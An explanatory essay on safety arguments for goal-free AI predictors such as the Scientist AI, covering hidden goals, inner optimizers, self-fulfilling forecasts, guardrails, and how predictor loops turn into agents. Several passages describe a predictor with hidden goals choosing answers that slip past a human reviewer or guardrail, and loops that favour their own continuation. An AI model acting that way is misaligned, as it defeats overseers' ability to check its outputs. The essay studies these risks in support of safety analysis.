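# Single-claim and multi-leg safety arguments for non-agentic AI

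## What a goal-free predictor is and how the parts of a safety argument combine

A non-agentic predictor is an AI system built to answer questions with probabilities, not to take actions. For example, a user might ask whether a new compound will damage the liver and supply a candidate answer, and the system would return the probability that the answer is correct. Some researchers propose such systems as a safer alternative to AI agents, which observe their surroundings and act in pursuit of goals. One proposal is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues set out in 2025 and have since developed further at the research organisation LawZero.

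The case for trusting a predictor usually starts from the single claim that the trained system does not choose its outputs to bring about outcomes it prefers. This is called the goal-freeness claim, or non-agency claim. The term *hidden goals* refers to the situation in which this claim is false and nobody has noticed. Whether the system is still safe in that situation depends on the rest of the argument, particularly on whether any part of it holds without the claim.

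### Why a predictor should be safer than an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) is not, as long as its training only pushes it towards the probabilities that the data support. If the developers then give one category double weight, the classifier has a preference. Under this definition, a system can contain a great deal of knowledge about goals without having one.

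A goal-free predictor is expected to be safer largely because it has no preference among outcomes, so it gains nothing from staying switched on. An agent, by contrast, will do better at almost any goal if it stays switched on, controls more resources and meets less interference. Self-preservation and power-seeking are therefore useful even to agents with harmless aims, and more capable agents are more likely to act on this.

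An ideal predictor also has less room for choice. Given a body of data and a starting assumption about which explanations are likely (the prior), probability theory fixes one correct answer to each question, and training pushes the predictor toward that answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call such a predictor disinterested because its reports depend on the prior, the type of model and the data, and not on what happens after somebody reads them. They also call it honest, meaning that it is never wrong on purpose, though it can still be wrong because it has too little data or computing power.

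### How training could still produce hidden goals

Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs score well. Many different internal procedures can produce the same score, and some of them might include a goal. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes one form of this problem, goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but unintended behaviour after deployment.

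Bengio and colleagues (2026) identify two likely sources of unintended goals in current language models. Training on human text rewards imitating people, who have drives. Later training on human raters' approval rewards answers for their effect on the rater. The Scientist AI design is meant to remove both sources. An inner optimizer, a goal-pursuing procedure that the training objective never rewarded, could still form inside the network. The LawZero researchers argue that their training method makes a dangerous inner optimizer very improbable, but they name it as the remaining concern.

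According to the 2025 paper, an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. Suppose a developer scores versions of a forecasting system on how many of their forecasts come true over several years, and keeps the best. A user asks whether a certain bank will fail this year. If the system answers 95%, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it answers 5%, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards. A system that has picked up a preference for high scores could choose the answer that makes later forecasts easier, and a market with one bank fewer may be easier to forecast. Nobody gave it the goal of closing banks, and a check of its track record would find only good forecasts. LawZero's design rules out this way of scoring, but a less careful developer might use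 it.

### Legs, premises and fallbacks

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry began using the method formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and researchers now apply it to advanced AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common structure of claims, arguments and evidence. For a predictor, the claim might be that it cannot contact outside machines. The evidence might be a test of the network, and the argument would be the reasoning that connects the test to the claim.

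A leg is a line of argument that, if sound, is enough by itself to support the safety conclusion. A simple leg for a predictor might have four premises:

1. The training data contain what the developer says they contain.
2. Training never rewarded the system for the effects of its answers.
3. Training of that kind does not produce goals by accident.
4. No later modification gave the system a goal.

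This is a conjunctive argument, which supports its conclusion only if all its premises hold. The developer could add a second leg: the system runs on an isolated computer and can answer only yes or no, so it could do little damage even if it had a goal. A leg meant to keep the system safe despite hidden goals is a fallback leg. Together, the two legs form a disjunctive argument, which supports its conclusion if at least one leg holds. The fallback leg is itself conjunctive, because it needs all its own premises to hold, including that the computer really is isolated.

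Argumentation theorists have a similar pair of terms, which go back to a 1977 textbook by Stephen Thomas. Premises are linked when they support a conclusion only in combination, and convergent when each supplies a separate reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* illustrates linkage with a detective's inference that George is not the murderer because the murderer was very strong. The inference also needs the unstated premise that George is not very strong, and neither premise supports the conclusion alone. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (Hitchcock, 2014) illustrates convergence with the case against capital punishment, where the impossibility of reversing a wrongful execution and the human rights codes against cruel punishment are separate reasons to oppose it.

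A conjunctive argument, then, has linked premises. Legs resemble convergent reasons, but convergent reasons may each be weak and persuade only together, whereas each leg must be sufficient on its own. Hitchcock distinguishes convergent reasons within one argument from several complete arguments for the same conclusion, such as the hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem. Legs are complete arguments in this sense. Hitchcock recommends assessing each complete argument as if the others did not exist.

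Hitchcock also warns against assuming that one false premise defeats a linked argument. In his example, two true premises about the atmosphere of Mars establish that the planet has no life, and a third premise, that Mars is an asteroid, is false. The conclusion still follows from the first two. A reviewer who finds a false premise in a safety leg likewise needs to check whether the leg's conclusion depends on it. *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2006) questions whether the distinction between linked and convergent arguments is real. The difficulty is smaller in a safety case than in everyday talk, because the developer can state which premises each leg depends on.

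If the leg did need the false premise, its conclusion loses its support but may still be true. Reasoning that "if the predictor has no goals it is safe; it has goals; so it is unsafe" is denying the antecedent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the formal fallacies. A predictor with hidden goals might be harmless for reasons nobody has written down, such as being too weak to do damage or having only trivial preferences. But a developer whose only leg has failed has not shown that the system is safe, which is what a safety case has to do.

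### Controlling what a system wants and what it can do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), divides methods for controlling a powerful AI into two groups. Motivation selection shapes what the system tries to do. Capability control limits what it can do, for example by confining it or by installing tripwires that shut it down. The goal-freeness claim relies on a limiting case of motivation selection, in which the developers try to produce a system that has no preferences about the world.

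Fallback legs come mostly from capability control. They may cut the system's affordances, meaning the actions it can take and the channels through which it can affect the world. A predictor has few affordances but always some, since people read its answers and act on them. Fallbacks may also cut its output bandwidth, the number of bits its answers can carry to the outside. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write that earlier work on question-answering AIs tried to contain a finished superintelligence, while their own method trains the system in containment so that preferences are unlikely to form.

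A guardrail, a check that withholds an output or action when the estimated harm is too high, is harder to classify. Like any capability control, it restricts what gets out. But if the predictor itself estimates the harm, the guardrail works only while its estimates are honest, so it also depends on motivation selection.

That dependence is easy to miss because "independent" has two meanings. Legs are independently sufficient if each would be enough without the others. They are statistically independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. A footbridge may hang from two cables that can each carry the full load, but if both are fixed to the same anchor block, one crack in the block brings the bridge down. For a predictor, the common-cause probability *c* is the probability that a shared flaw defeats the goal-freeness claim and all the fallback legs together.

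Philosophers disagree about how much a second argument for the same conclusion adds. Hitchcock reports that John Pollock doubted that separate arguments add up, and thought a conclusion was only as well justified as its strongest argument made it. Selinger (2014) held that each new argument with independent premises removes part of the remaining doubt. On Selinger's scale, where ½ is neutral and 1 is full acceptance, two arguments worth ¾ each bring the conclusion to ⅞. For the legs of a safety argument, either view can be right, depending on how the legs' failures are related. If whatever defeats the first leg always defeats the second, the second adds nothing, which agrees with Pollock. If the failures are independent, the doubts multiply and the combined doubt is smaller, much as Selinger held.

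### How much doubt a fallback permits

Three quantities are enough to state the basic rule:

- *r*, the risk target, is the highest acceptable probability of catastrophic harm from hidden goals.
- *p* is the probability that the predictor has hidden goals.
- *f* is the probability that every fallback leg fails, given that the predictor has hidden goals.

Assume that hidden goals lead to catastrophe only if every fallback fails too. The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The probability of hidden goals with no working fallback is therefore *p* × *f*. On the cautious assumption that catastrophe always follows, this is also the probability of harm, and it must not exceed the target:

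*p* × *f* ≤ *r*, and so *p* ≤ *r* / *f*.

The developer's confidence in goal-freeness has to be at least 1 − *r*/*f*.

This example uses a target of 1 in 10,000 only to keep the arithmetic easy. Without a fallback leg, nothing would prevent hidden goals from causing harm, so *f* = 1. Then *p* may be at most 0.0001, and the goal-freeness claim needs 99.99% confidence. If there are fallbacks that would fail in 1 of 100 cases in which the predictor had hidden goals, then *f* = 0.01. In that case *p* may be as high as 0.01, a hundred times the earlier limit, and 99% confidence is enough. That is still demanding for a claim about the inside of a neural network.

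This calculation depends heavily on the condition "given that the predictor has hidden goals". Suppose the fallback is a human reviewer who reads every answer. When the predictor is honest, the reviewer misses one dangerous answer in a thousand. A predictor with hidden goals could pick the answers most likely to get past the reviewer, and the failure rate might then rise to one in two. If *p* is 0.01, the reviewer's average failure rate over both situations is only about 0.6%, because the predictor is very likely to be honest. A developer who multiplies 0.01 by 0.006 gets 0.00006, which is well below the target. The correct product is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is fifty times the target. With *f* at 0.5, the rule requires 99.98% confidence in goal-freeness, almost as much as with no reviewer at all. Failure rates from well-behaved systems are thus poor evidence about *f*, and a developer has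 to estimate how the fallback would do against a system trying to defeat it.

Unlike extra legs, extra premises within a leg weaken it, because each one is another thing that can be false. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of the four premises listed earlier. If the premises are statistically independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Even if they are not independent, the probability is at least 80%, because each premise has a 5% chance of failing and the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of the four, which is 20%. The probability is at most 95%, which it reaches if all four would fail in exactly the same circumstances.

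These figures apply when true premises guarantee the conclusion. In many arguments, true premises only make the conclusion more probable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) points out. If goal-freeness were only 95% probable when all four premises were true, the 81% would fall to about 77%.

The missing 19% in the independent case is an upper bound on *p*. The actual value may be lower, since a predictor may be free of goals even if the argument for it fails, but the developer needs evidence from outside the leg to assume so. To meet the target without a fallback, the four premises can have a total doubt of at most 0.01%, far less than 19%. If they share that doubt equally and the developer assumes nothing about how they depend on each other, each premise needs 99.9975% confidence. With fallbacks at *f* = 0.01, each needs 99.75%.

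## The 2025 Scientist AI proposal and its three conditions for dangerous agency

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI and argued that an AI system needs three properties to be dangerous in the way a powerful agent is. Removing any one of them would be enough to prevent that danger, so their safety argument does not depend only on the system having no goals. If they are right, a predictor with hidden goals could still be safe because it lacks one of the other two properties.

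### A world model and an inference machine

The Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates theories about what causes what, and weights each one by its simplicity and how well it fits the data. The inference machine takes a question and a proposed answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct by averaging over the theories.

Suppose the world model has two theories about a new compound. The first, with a weight of 30%, is that the compound blocks a liver enzyme, which would make liver damage 80% likely. The second, with a weight of 70%, is that the body clears the compound quickly, which would make damage 5% likely. The inference machine should return 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%. A system that kept only the higher-weighted theory would return 5%, which badly underestimates the risk.

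Averaging over every possible theory would take too much computation, so a neural network learns to approximate the result, partly from artificial examples that the world model produces. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. They expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the one correct probability for each question. They therefore think the Scientist AI becomes safer as it grows, whereas agents become more dangerous.

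The design also separates what is true from what people have written. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, gives the example of an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would learn to repeat it. If the training data instead recorded only that certain people wrote the sentence, a system would learn something about those people and could still conclude that the Earth is round.

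In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail for other AI systems. They want to train the later, full system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people might have picked up human-like agency. The argument that the system has no goals is therefore much weaker for the guardrail than for the full system.

### Three pillars and three possible legs

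The 2025 paper calls the three properties the pillars of agency, and builds on earlier work by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark. The pillars are:

- **Affordances**, the actions open to the system. The authors' example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.
- **Goal-directedness**, the capacity to prefer one outcome to another.
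- **Intelligence**, the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

If dangerous agency requires all three pillars, a system that lacks any one of them is safe from it, so a safety argument has three possible legs, one for each pillar. A self-driving car has a goal and can act, but it may know too little beyond driving to escape human control. An intelligent system with strong preferences could not act on them if it had no way to affect the world. A predictor without goals would have no reason to use whatever influence it had.

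*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise treats goal-directed behaviour as risky only in combination with other capabilities, such as deception. This supports the idea that danger depends on several factors, but it does not establish that the three pillars are the right list or that removing one is always enough.

Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, so the two legs of their safety argument are constraints on its goal-directedness and its affordances. They have argued that either constraint would be enough, but they apply both because they consider redundancy essential in safety work. They think this is especially true for agency, because agency comes in degrees. If the predictor had hidden goals, the safety argument would depend on its restricted affordances.

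Some critics object that sufficient intelligence would by itself supply the other two pillars, goals and affordances. Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero have a good reply about goals. They point out that the laws of physics predict a system's future without favouring any outcome, and that a simulator based on them could be very powerful without having preferences. Accurate prediction therefore does not require preferences, although a particular training process might still produce them. The critics have a better case on affordances, since a more intelligent system can achieve more through the same channel. For example, if two forecasters can communicate only through a text box, the more persuasive one will have much more influence on readers.

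### Reduced pillars and removed pillars

The 2025 paper justifies redundancy on the grounds that agency comes in degrees, but this causes a problem for the rest of its argument. If agency comes in degrees, a pillar can be reduced without being removed, and the paper claims only to reduce affordances greatly. If danger requires all three pillars, removing one is enough to prevent it, but that doesn't establish how far a pillar must be reduced.

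Suppose, for illustration, that danger were the product of three scores, one for each pillar. (Nobody has such a scale, and the real relationship may be nothing like a product.) Cutting both affordances and goal-directedness to a tenth would cut the danger to a hundredth, but a hundredfold increase in intelligence would restore it. If either affordances or goal-directedness were zero, the danger would be zero at any level of intelligence. So a developer who has only reduced those two pillars has to reassess the danger with every more capable version, which would be unnecessary if one of them had been removed entirely.

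The same holds for *f*, the probability that the fallback fails given hidden goals. If the AI had no affordances, *f* would be zero and the developer would not need any confidence that the AI lacks goals. If its affordances are only reduced, *f* is positive and probably rises with capability.

LawZero's wording has since become more cautious. The 2025 paper states that eliminating any one pillar would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk, and soon afterwards restates this as eliminating agency altogether. In the March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues write that removing one pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks". They also define an entity as agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars, whereas the 2025 definition required only that it could make choices in all three senses.

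The 2026 claim is easier to defend than the 2025 claim, but it makes each missing pillar a reason of some weight rather than a leg of the safety argument. The developer must still show that these reasons are sufficient together, which requires estimating how much protection the restricted affordances would give if the predictor did have goals. Neither paper offers such an estimate.

The overview also newly describes the system as a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an estimator that assigns the probabilities. The generator can be allowed to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments because the estimator judges them. This leaves developers a smaller component to keep neutral, but it makes the system depend more heavily on the estimator, which could approve whatever the generator proposed if it had hidden goals.

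It might help in that case that the system Fornasiere and colleagues propose has to explain its predictions through causal models that people can inspect. They expect this to make an estimator's preferences harder to hide. That would be a useful check, but it is an expectation about a system still under construction. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a process hidden in the weights could give plausible explanations and still underestimate harm in a coordinated way. Their formal bound covers only how probable such a predictor is and does not limit what it could do.

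### Answers as actions

People act on a predictor's answers, so developers cannot completely remove the predictor's affordances. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through its operators. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and classifies a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world as an agent. Its actions are pieces of text, and it has less control and bandwidth than other agents.

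How much an answer can do depends on what people connect it to. Suppose the Scientist AI puts a compound's risk of liver damage at 3%. A toxicologist might weigh this figure alongside laboratory results, but if software automatically starts a trial for every compound below 5%, the figure alone determines whether the trial starts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes how a language model's output may now edit a code repository or move a physical instrument, and notes that changing the interface can materially change a coding agent's performance even when the model stays the same. A developer therefore can't establish a predictor's affordances by examining the predictor alone.

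Besides single probabilities, the Scientist AI would give explanations that users could question in increasing detail. It would also propose experiments for people to carry out, favouring those likely to reduce uncertainty the most. A predictor with hidden goals could use the explanations to persuade users, and the experiments to get people to do laboratory work that serves those goals. Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to screen the proposed experiments. Other researchers have proposed much tighter limits on what such a system may answer.

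The 2025 paper also counts an ideal predictor's lack of room for choice as a limit on its affordances, which is a weakness because that limit exists only if training has succeeded. A predictor with hidden goals might report 3% where the evidence supports 27.5%. This part of the affordance leg therefore fails if the goal-freeness claim does. The remaining limits are those that hold regardless of the predictor's goals, such as the absence of an internet connection or a format that allows only numbers.

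### How agency might emerge by accident

The 2025 paper discusses several ways the Scientist AI might become agentic against its designers' intentions. One arises even without hidden goals, because a forecast can change the outcome it describes, as in the earlier bank example. When more than one forecast would prove accurate, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives, and a preference could influence the choice.

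Bengio and colleagues propose asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it unread. The bank then has one probability of failure, and the system has nothing to choose between. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a variant in which the system, during training, estimates how likely the event would be if it gave each of several answers. If more than one answer would prove accurate, a fixed rule chooses between them without regard to the consequences, perhaps by taking the one that commits least about the future. They say that evaluating these hypotheticals accurately is an open problem.

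Hypothetical questions also create a mathematical problem when their premises are impossible. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of *X*. If *X* is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. A question that contradicts the system's knowledge therefore restores the freedom that the designers wanted to remove. The proposed remedy is to reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

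To keep goals from forming in the first place, they rely on the following features of the design:

- Training uses a fixed set of data and changes only the network's own parameters, so the system gets no reward for affecting the world.
- The world model favours short theories. If a hidden agenda adds 10 bits to a theory's description, the theory's prior probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.
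- Computing power is limited, so a network that spent some of it on secret plans would predict less accurately.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a goal over time.

The factor of 1,024 makes the argument from short theories look more decisive than it is. The argument applies to the explicit theories that the world model produces, whereas an inner optimizer would form in the weights of a network. A theory that explains human behaviour must already describe agents who plan, so adding an agenda to it might take fewer extra bits than describing a planner from scratch. The argument from limited computing power applies to the network, but the penalty might be small if the secret plans were simple or rarely active. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this threat.

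Most of these measures lower *p*, the probability of hidden goals, but do little once such goals exist. A predictor with hidden goals could ignore the instruction to imagine a world without its own influence. It could also misjudge which premises are impossible, since the Scientist AI itself makes that estimate. The lack of memory could still serve as part of a fallback, because ordinary software can reset the system after every question, whatever its goals. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hidden agent might still work out its situation from clues in the question, and they recommend leaving any mention of the AI out of the question.

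### Turning a predictor into an agent

Users can also supply the missing memory. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) formally defines an "agentic machine", which has a set of possible states, a function that turns the current state into a prompt, and a harness, a program that combines the state with the model's response to produce the next state. The harness can hold all the memory, while the model treats each prompt as new.

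Suppose a user wants to double a company's sales and writes a program that stores this goal and a record of events. The program lists three possible actions and queries the Scientist AI for the probability that sales will double after each one. The Scientist AI returns 20%, 35% and 60%. The program carries out the third action through the company's accounts, records what happens and starts again.

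Even if every answer in this loop is honest, the line of code that picks the highest number supplies a preference, and the accounts supply affordances. The user has restored both pillars, so constraining two of them gives no more protection here than constraining one. The dangers of agency also return. If keeping the program running raises the chance of doubling sales, the loop will favour actions that keep it running, even though neither the user nor the predictor has self-preservation as a goal.

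Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that users might make this conversion intentionally or inadvertently. This has already happened with language models. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) cites AutoGPT, a program that let users chain calls to the language model GPT-4 and give it access to tools. There is also a steady incentive to do it. *From AGI to ASI* describes economic and practical pressure to reduce human involvement, and predicts that the most influential systems will be fully autonomous agents.

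Critics add that a system that never acts will be worse at science, because identifying causes usually requires intervening in the world. One reply is that the Scientist AI could learn from records of past experiments, and people could carry out the new ones it suggests. This answers the claim that such a system could not do science at all, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about competition, because a laboratory that must wait for people to approve and run each experiment has a reason to automate that step.

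A related objection is that a single question might be enough to create an AI agent. If asked how to cure cancer, the system could endorse a plan that involves building one. The best reply is that the inference machine only rates proposed answers, and people would still have to read the plan and carry it out. This reply is convincing for a short plan that people understand, but less convincing for a thousand-step plan that they follow on trust. The 2025 paper concedes that requests for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals.

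Bengio and colleagues (2026) give LawZero's fullest response to the problem of conversion. Where a system needs agency, they would put it in explicit, auditable code around the predictor. A reviewer can read a goal in a program far more easily than in a network's weights. But an audit helps only with code that the auditors see, and a written goal can still be a bad one. Their guarantees do not cover misuse or the safety of agentic scaffolds (the code that turns a model into an agent).

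Building such a loop does not make the goal-freeness claim false, because the predictor still has no goals. The rule *p* × *f* ≤ *r* covers only harm from hidden goals, so a developer needs a separate argument about what users might build. Loops do affect *f*, however, because a predictor with hidden goals can give its preferred action the highest probability, and the program will carry it out without a human reading it first. A developer who relies on limited affordances as a fallback therefore also has to prevent users from extending them.

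Bengio and colleagues propose that a second instance of the Scientist AI should check the first one's questions and answers for harm. They add that laws and treaties will be needed because technical measures cannot be enough. A second instance could stop an honest predictor from helping a malicious user. It offers much less protection against hidden goals, because the same training could have given them to both instances. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one layer in a wider system, to be supplemented by "heterogeneous and partially independent controls". A control that works differently from the predictor is less likely to share its flaws.

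## LawZero's 2026 safety argument and what it needs to hold

The 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI constrained both the system's goals and its affordances. LawZero's more mathematical argument, released in July 2026, concentrates on goals. In it, Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor whose answers cause serious harm. They reason that almost all the ways a predictor can be wrong are harmless, and that training that never rewards a predictor for its effects does not favor the harmful ones.

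The paper makes two arguments, one that the predictor will be accurate and one that it will be safe, and states that they hold independently. Because the arguments have different conclusions, they are not automatically two legs of a safety case, but the paper also uses the accuracy argument to build a second argument for safety.

### Training that ignores consequences

A training process is consequence-invariant if it never favours one version of the predictor over another because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of their answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the objective that scores the predictor, the procedure that updates its weights and the choice of which saved version to keep.

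The predictor can still learn about effects. Suppose a user asks how likely a bank is to fail if a newspaper publishes a pessimistic forecast. Training can score the answer against what the existing data imply about banks and newspapers. But the developers must not publish the forecast, wait to see whether the bank fails, and then use the outcome to adjust that predictor or choose between saved versions. They can add the outcome to the data for a later training run, where it counts as one more observation.

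The paper also defines consequence invariance formally. If two possible futures share the same past and have equal probability under the prior, swapping them must not change how the training process treats the predictor.

They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. The predictor's forecast influences the direction, and any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so requiring accuracy alone doesn't stop the predictor from steering the marker. Because left and right are mirror images here, an invariant predictor that pushes the marker right at 3 must push it left equally hard at −3. It cannot steer the marker to 5 from every starting point, because that would require pushing right at both 3 and −3. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, and the authors acknowledge this gap.

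A randomly initialised network will almost certainly break this symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to satisfy it. They add that the symmetry is difficult to verify from the system's behaviour. Their introduction describes the predictor as having no stake in the outcomes of its predictions, but the training requirement establishes only that training does not give it one. The rest of the argument has to show that a stake is unlikely to arise in some other way, or at least that it is unlikely to do harm if it does.

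### Which predictors count as dangerous

The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. Before the system gives any answer, a guardrail compares the probability of that event if the system gives the answer with the probability if it gives none. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The guardrail measures this increase in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. If an answer raised the odds of harm tenfold, from 1:10,000 to 1:1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.7, roughly a doubling of the odds, would withhold that answer.

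Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its whole deployment, with the guardrail running, raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a second threshold compared with a system that never answers. The definition takes its probabilities from the honest posterior, meaning the ideal answers that training aims at, rather than from the predictor's own estimates.

Hidden goals are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a predictor dangerous in this sense. Ordinary errors could happen to line up in a harmful way, while a predictor with hidden goals may have only trivial ones or be stopped by the guardrail. Because the definition already includes the guardrail, a bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor is closer to a bound on *p* × *f* than on *p*. Multiplying that bound by the guardrail's failure rate would count the guardrail twice.

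### Loss bands and the theorem

The loss measures how far a predictor's answers are from the honest posterior, averaged over the training questions. A predictor with zero loss would match the honest posterior exactly, but real training stops before the loss reaches zero, and a network might be dangerous at some point along the way. LawZero therefore groups predictors with nearly the same loss into "loss bands".

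For example, two medical students might each get 20 exam questions wrong, one through scattered slips and the other by getting every question about overdoses wrong. They would have the same mark, but the second would be much more dangerous on a ward. Similarly, predictors in the same loss band are about equally inaccurate, but a few are dangerous because of where their errors fall.

The central result, Theorem 5.26, is:

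Probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Before training, the randomly initialised networks can be grouped into bands by loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any of these bands. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If training raised that fraction from one in a million to one in a thousand in some band, C_bad would be at least 1,000.

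Suppose R_shell is 1 in a billion and C_bad is 10,000. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most 1 in 100,000. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

The proof is short. The dangerous fraction in any band is initially at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average of the fractions after training, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once the reader grants the condition on C_bad. They write that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice, and the difficult question is how large these factors are.

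A developer's confidence in the result therefore depends mostly on confidence in the factors. If a developer is 90% sure that the factors are as small as in the first example, there is a 10% chance that the theorem gives no useful limit, so the probability of a dangerous predictor could be slightly over 10%. To meet a target of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need to be more than 99.99% sure.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

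The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Since the guardrail checks each answer, a harmful plan would need it to wrongly judge a long series of answers safe, all serving the same plan. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this to Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player has to find about 100 such moves, random play wins with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

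The 2026 paper gives a similar example, in which the predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and the harmful event is severe harm to the mental health of 100 initially healthy users. To allow this harm, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 critical turns of conversation with each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

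The authors warn that this is only an illustration, that the theorem does not assume independence, and that R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors with the whole pattern. Independence would be a poor assumption here because a single mistake, such as believing that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could lead a predictor to give all 10,000 approvals. If one predictor in 1,000 in some band had made this mistake, R_shell would be at least 1 in 1,000, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for any C_bad of 1,000 or more. A hidden goal would also correlate errors, because one goal can produce any number of errors that serve it.

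A more detailed bound in the appendix shows what has to be true. Within a band, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most *e* raised to the power of

localisation + distortion + patterns − sparsity.

- **Localisation** is how far training can concentrate on dangerous predictors by following features that it can detect.
- **Distortion** is how far the random starting networks already lean towards danger.
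- **Patterns** is the logarithm of the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm.
- **Sparsity** is how rare each pattern is among predictors with the same loss. It grows with the number of ways in which those predictors can differ.

With invented values of 20, 5, 15 and 60, the exponent is −20 and the bound is about 2 in a billion. If sparsity were 30 instead of 60, the exponent would be +10 and the bound would exceed 1, so it would rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors vary widely without changing their loss. A mistaken belief that is easy to learn and barely reduces accuracy might have this effect.

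The argument also assumes that training starts from random weights. The paper rules out building the predictor on a pre-trained language model, but for a different reason. Its guarantees rely on training with enough data that separate facts from people's claims. Under LawZero's short-term plan to fine-tune such a model as a guardrail, R_shell would be a fraction of a different starting population, made up of networks that have already learned to imitate people.

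### Whether training could make them common

The Go example also shows why rarity is not enough. Winning strategies are extremely rare among random ones, yet Go programs learn them because their training rewards winning. C_bad has to be small to rule out something similar for dangerous predictors, and LawZero expects it to be small because of consequence-invariance. LawZero compares a harmful plan to a needle in a haystack, which a search can reliably find only with a signal that it is getting closer, and LawZero's training process provides no such signal.

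This removes the direct route but leaves an indirect one. Training might favour dangerous predictors by accident if whatever makes a network dangerous also makes it accurate. For example, networks that can plan might be better at predicting people who plan, and some might use that ability to pursue their own goals. Selecting for accuracy would then make the dangerous networks more common too.

Bengio and colleagues accept that consequence-invariance does not rule this out. They expect the effect to be limited, because the features that training responds to would have to contain detailed information about a particular harm. They propose comparing predictors with similar losses and checking whether any signal available to the training procedure, such as gradient size, predicts which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group. If any such signal does, C_bad might be large.

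Their expectation is plausible for a narrowly specified harm. It is less convincing for a general tendency such as seeking influence, because that tendency could lead to many different harms even if training carried no information about any specific one.

### How the premises fit together

The authors list four ingredients of their safety argument:

1. The theorem, with its condition that training can enrich the dangerous group only by a limited factor.
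2. A small fraction of dangerous predictors in every loss band.
3. Consequence-invariant training, together with explicit, audited rules for any choices that the surrounding code makes.
4. A neutral target, meaning that the prior and the data serve only to describe the world.

They later add guardrail adequacy, the condition that an honest predictor behind the guardrail would stay within the permitted risk over the whole deployment. Checking answers one at a time does not ensure this. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, far below the guardrail's threshold of 0.7. If the increases add up, they total 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. Developers therefore have to check or assume guardrail adequacy for each harmful event and each deployment.

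The bound depends only on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, and the other conditions are mostly reasons to expect both to be small. Consequence-invariance supports a small C_bad, but how informative the bound is depends on C_bad's actual size, regardless of whether the developer followed that rule. The formal condition requires only that C_bad be finite, so the claim that it is small is always an additional one.

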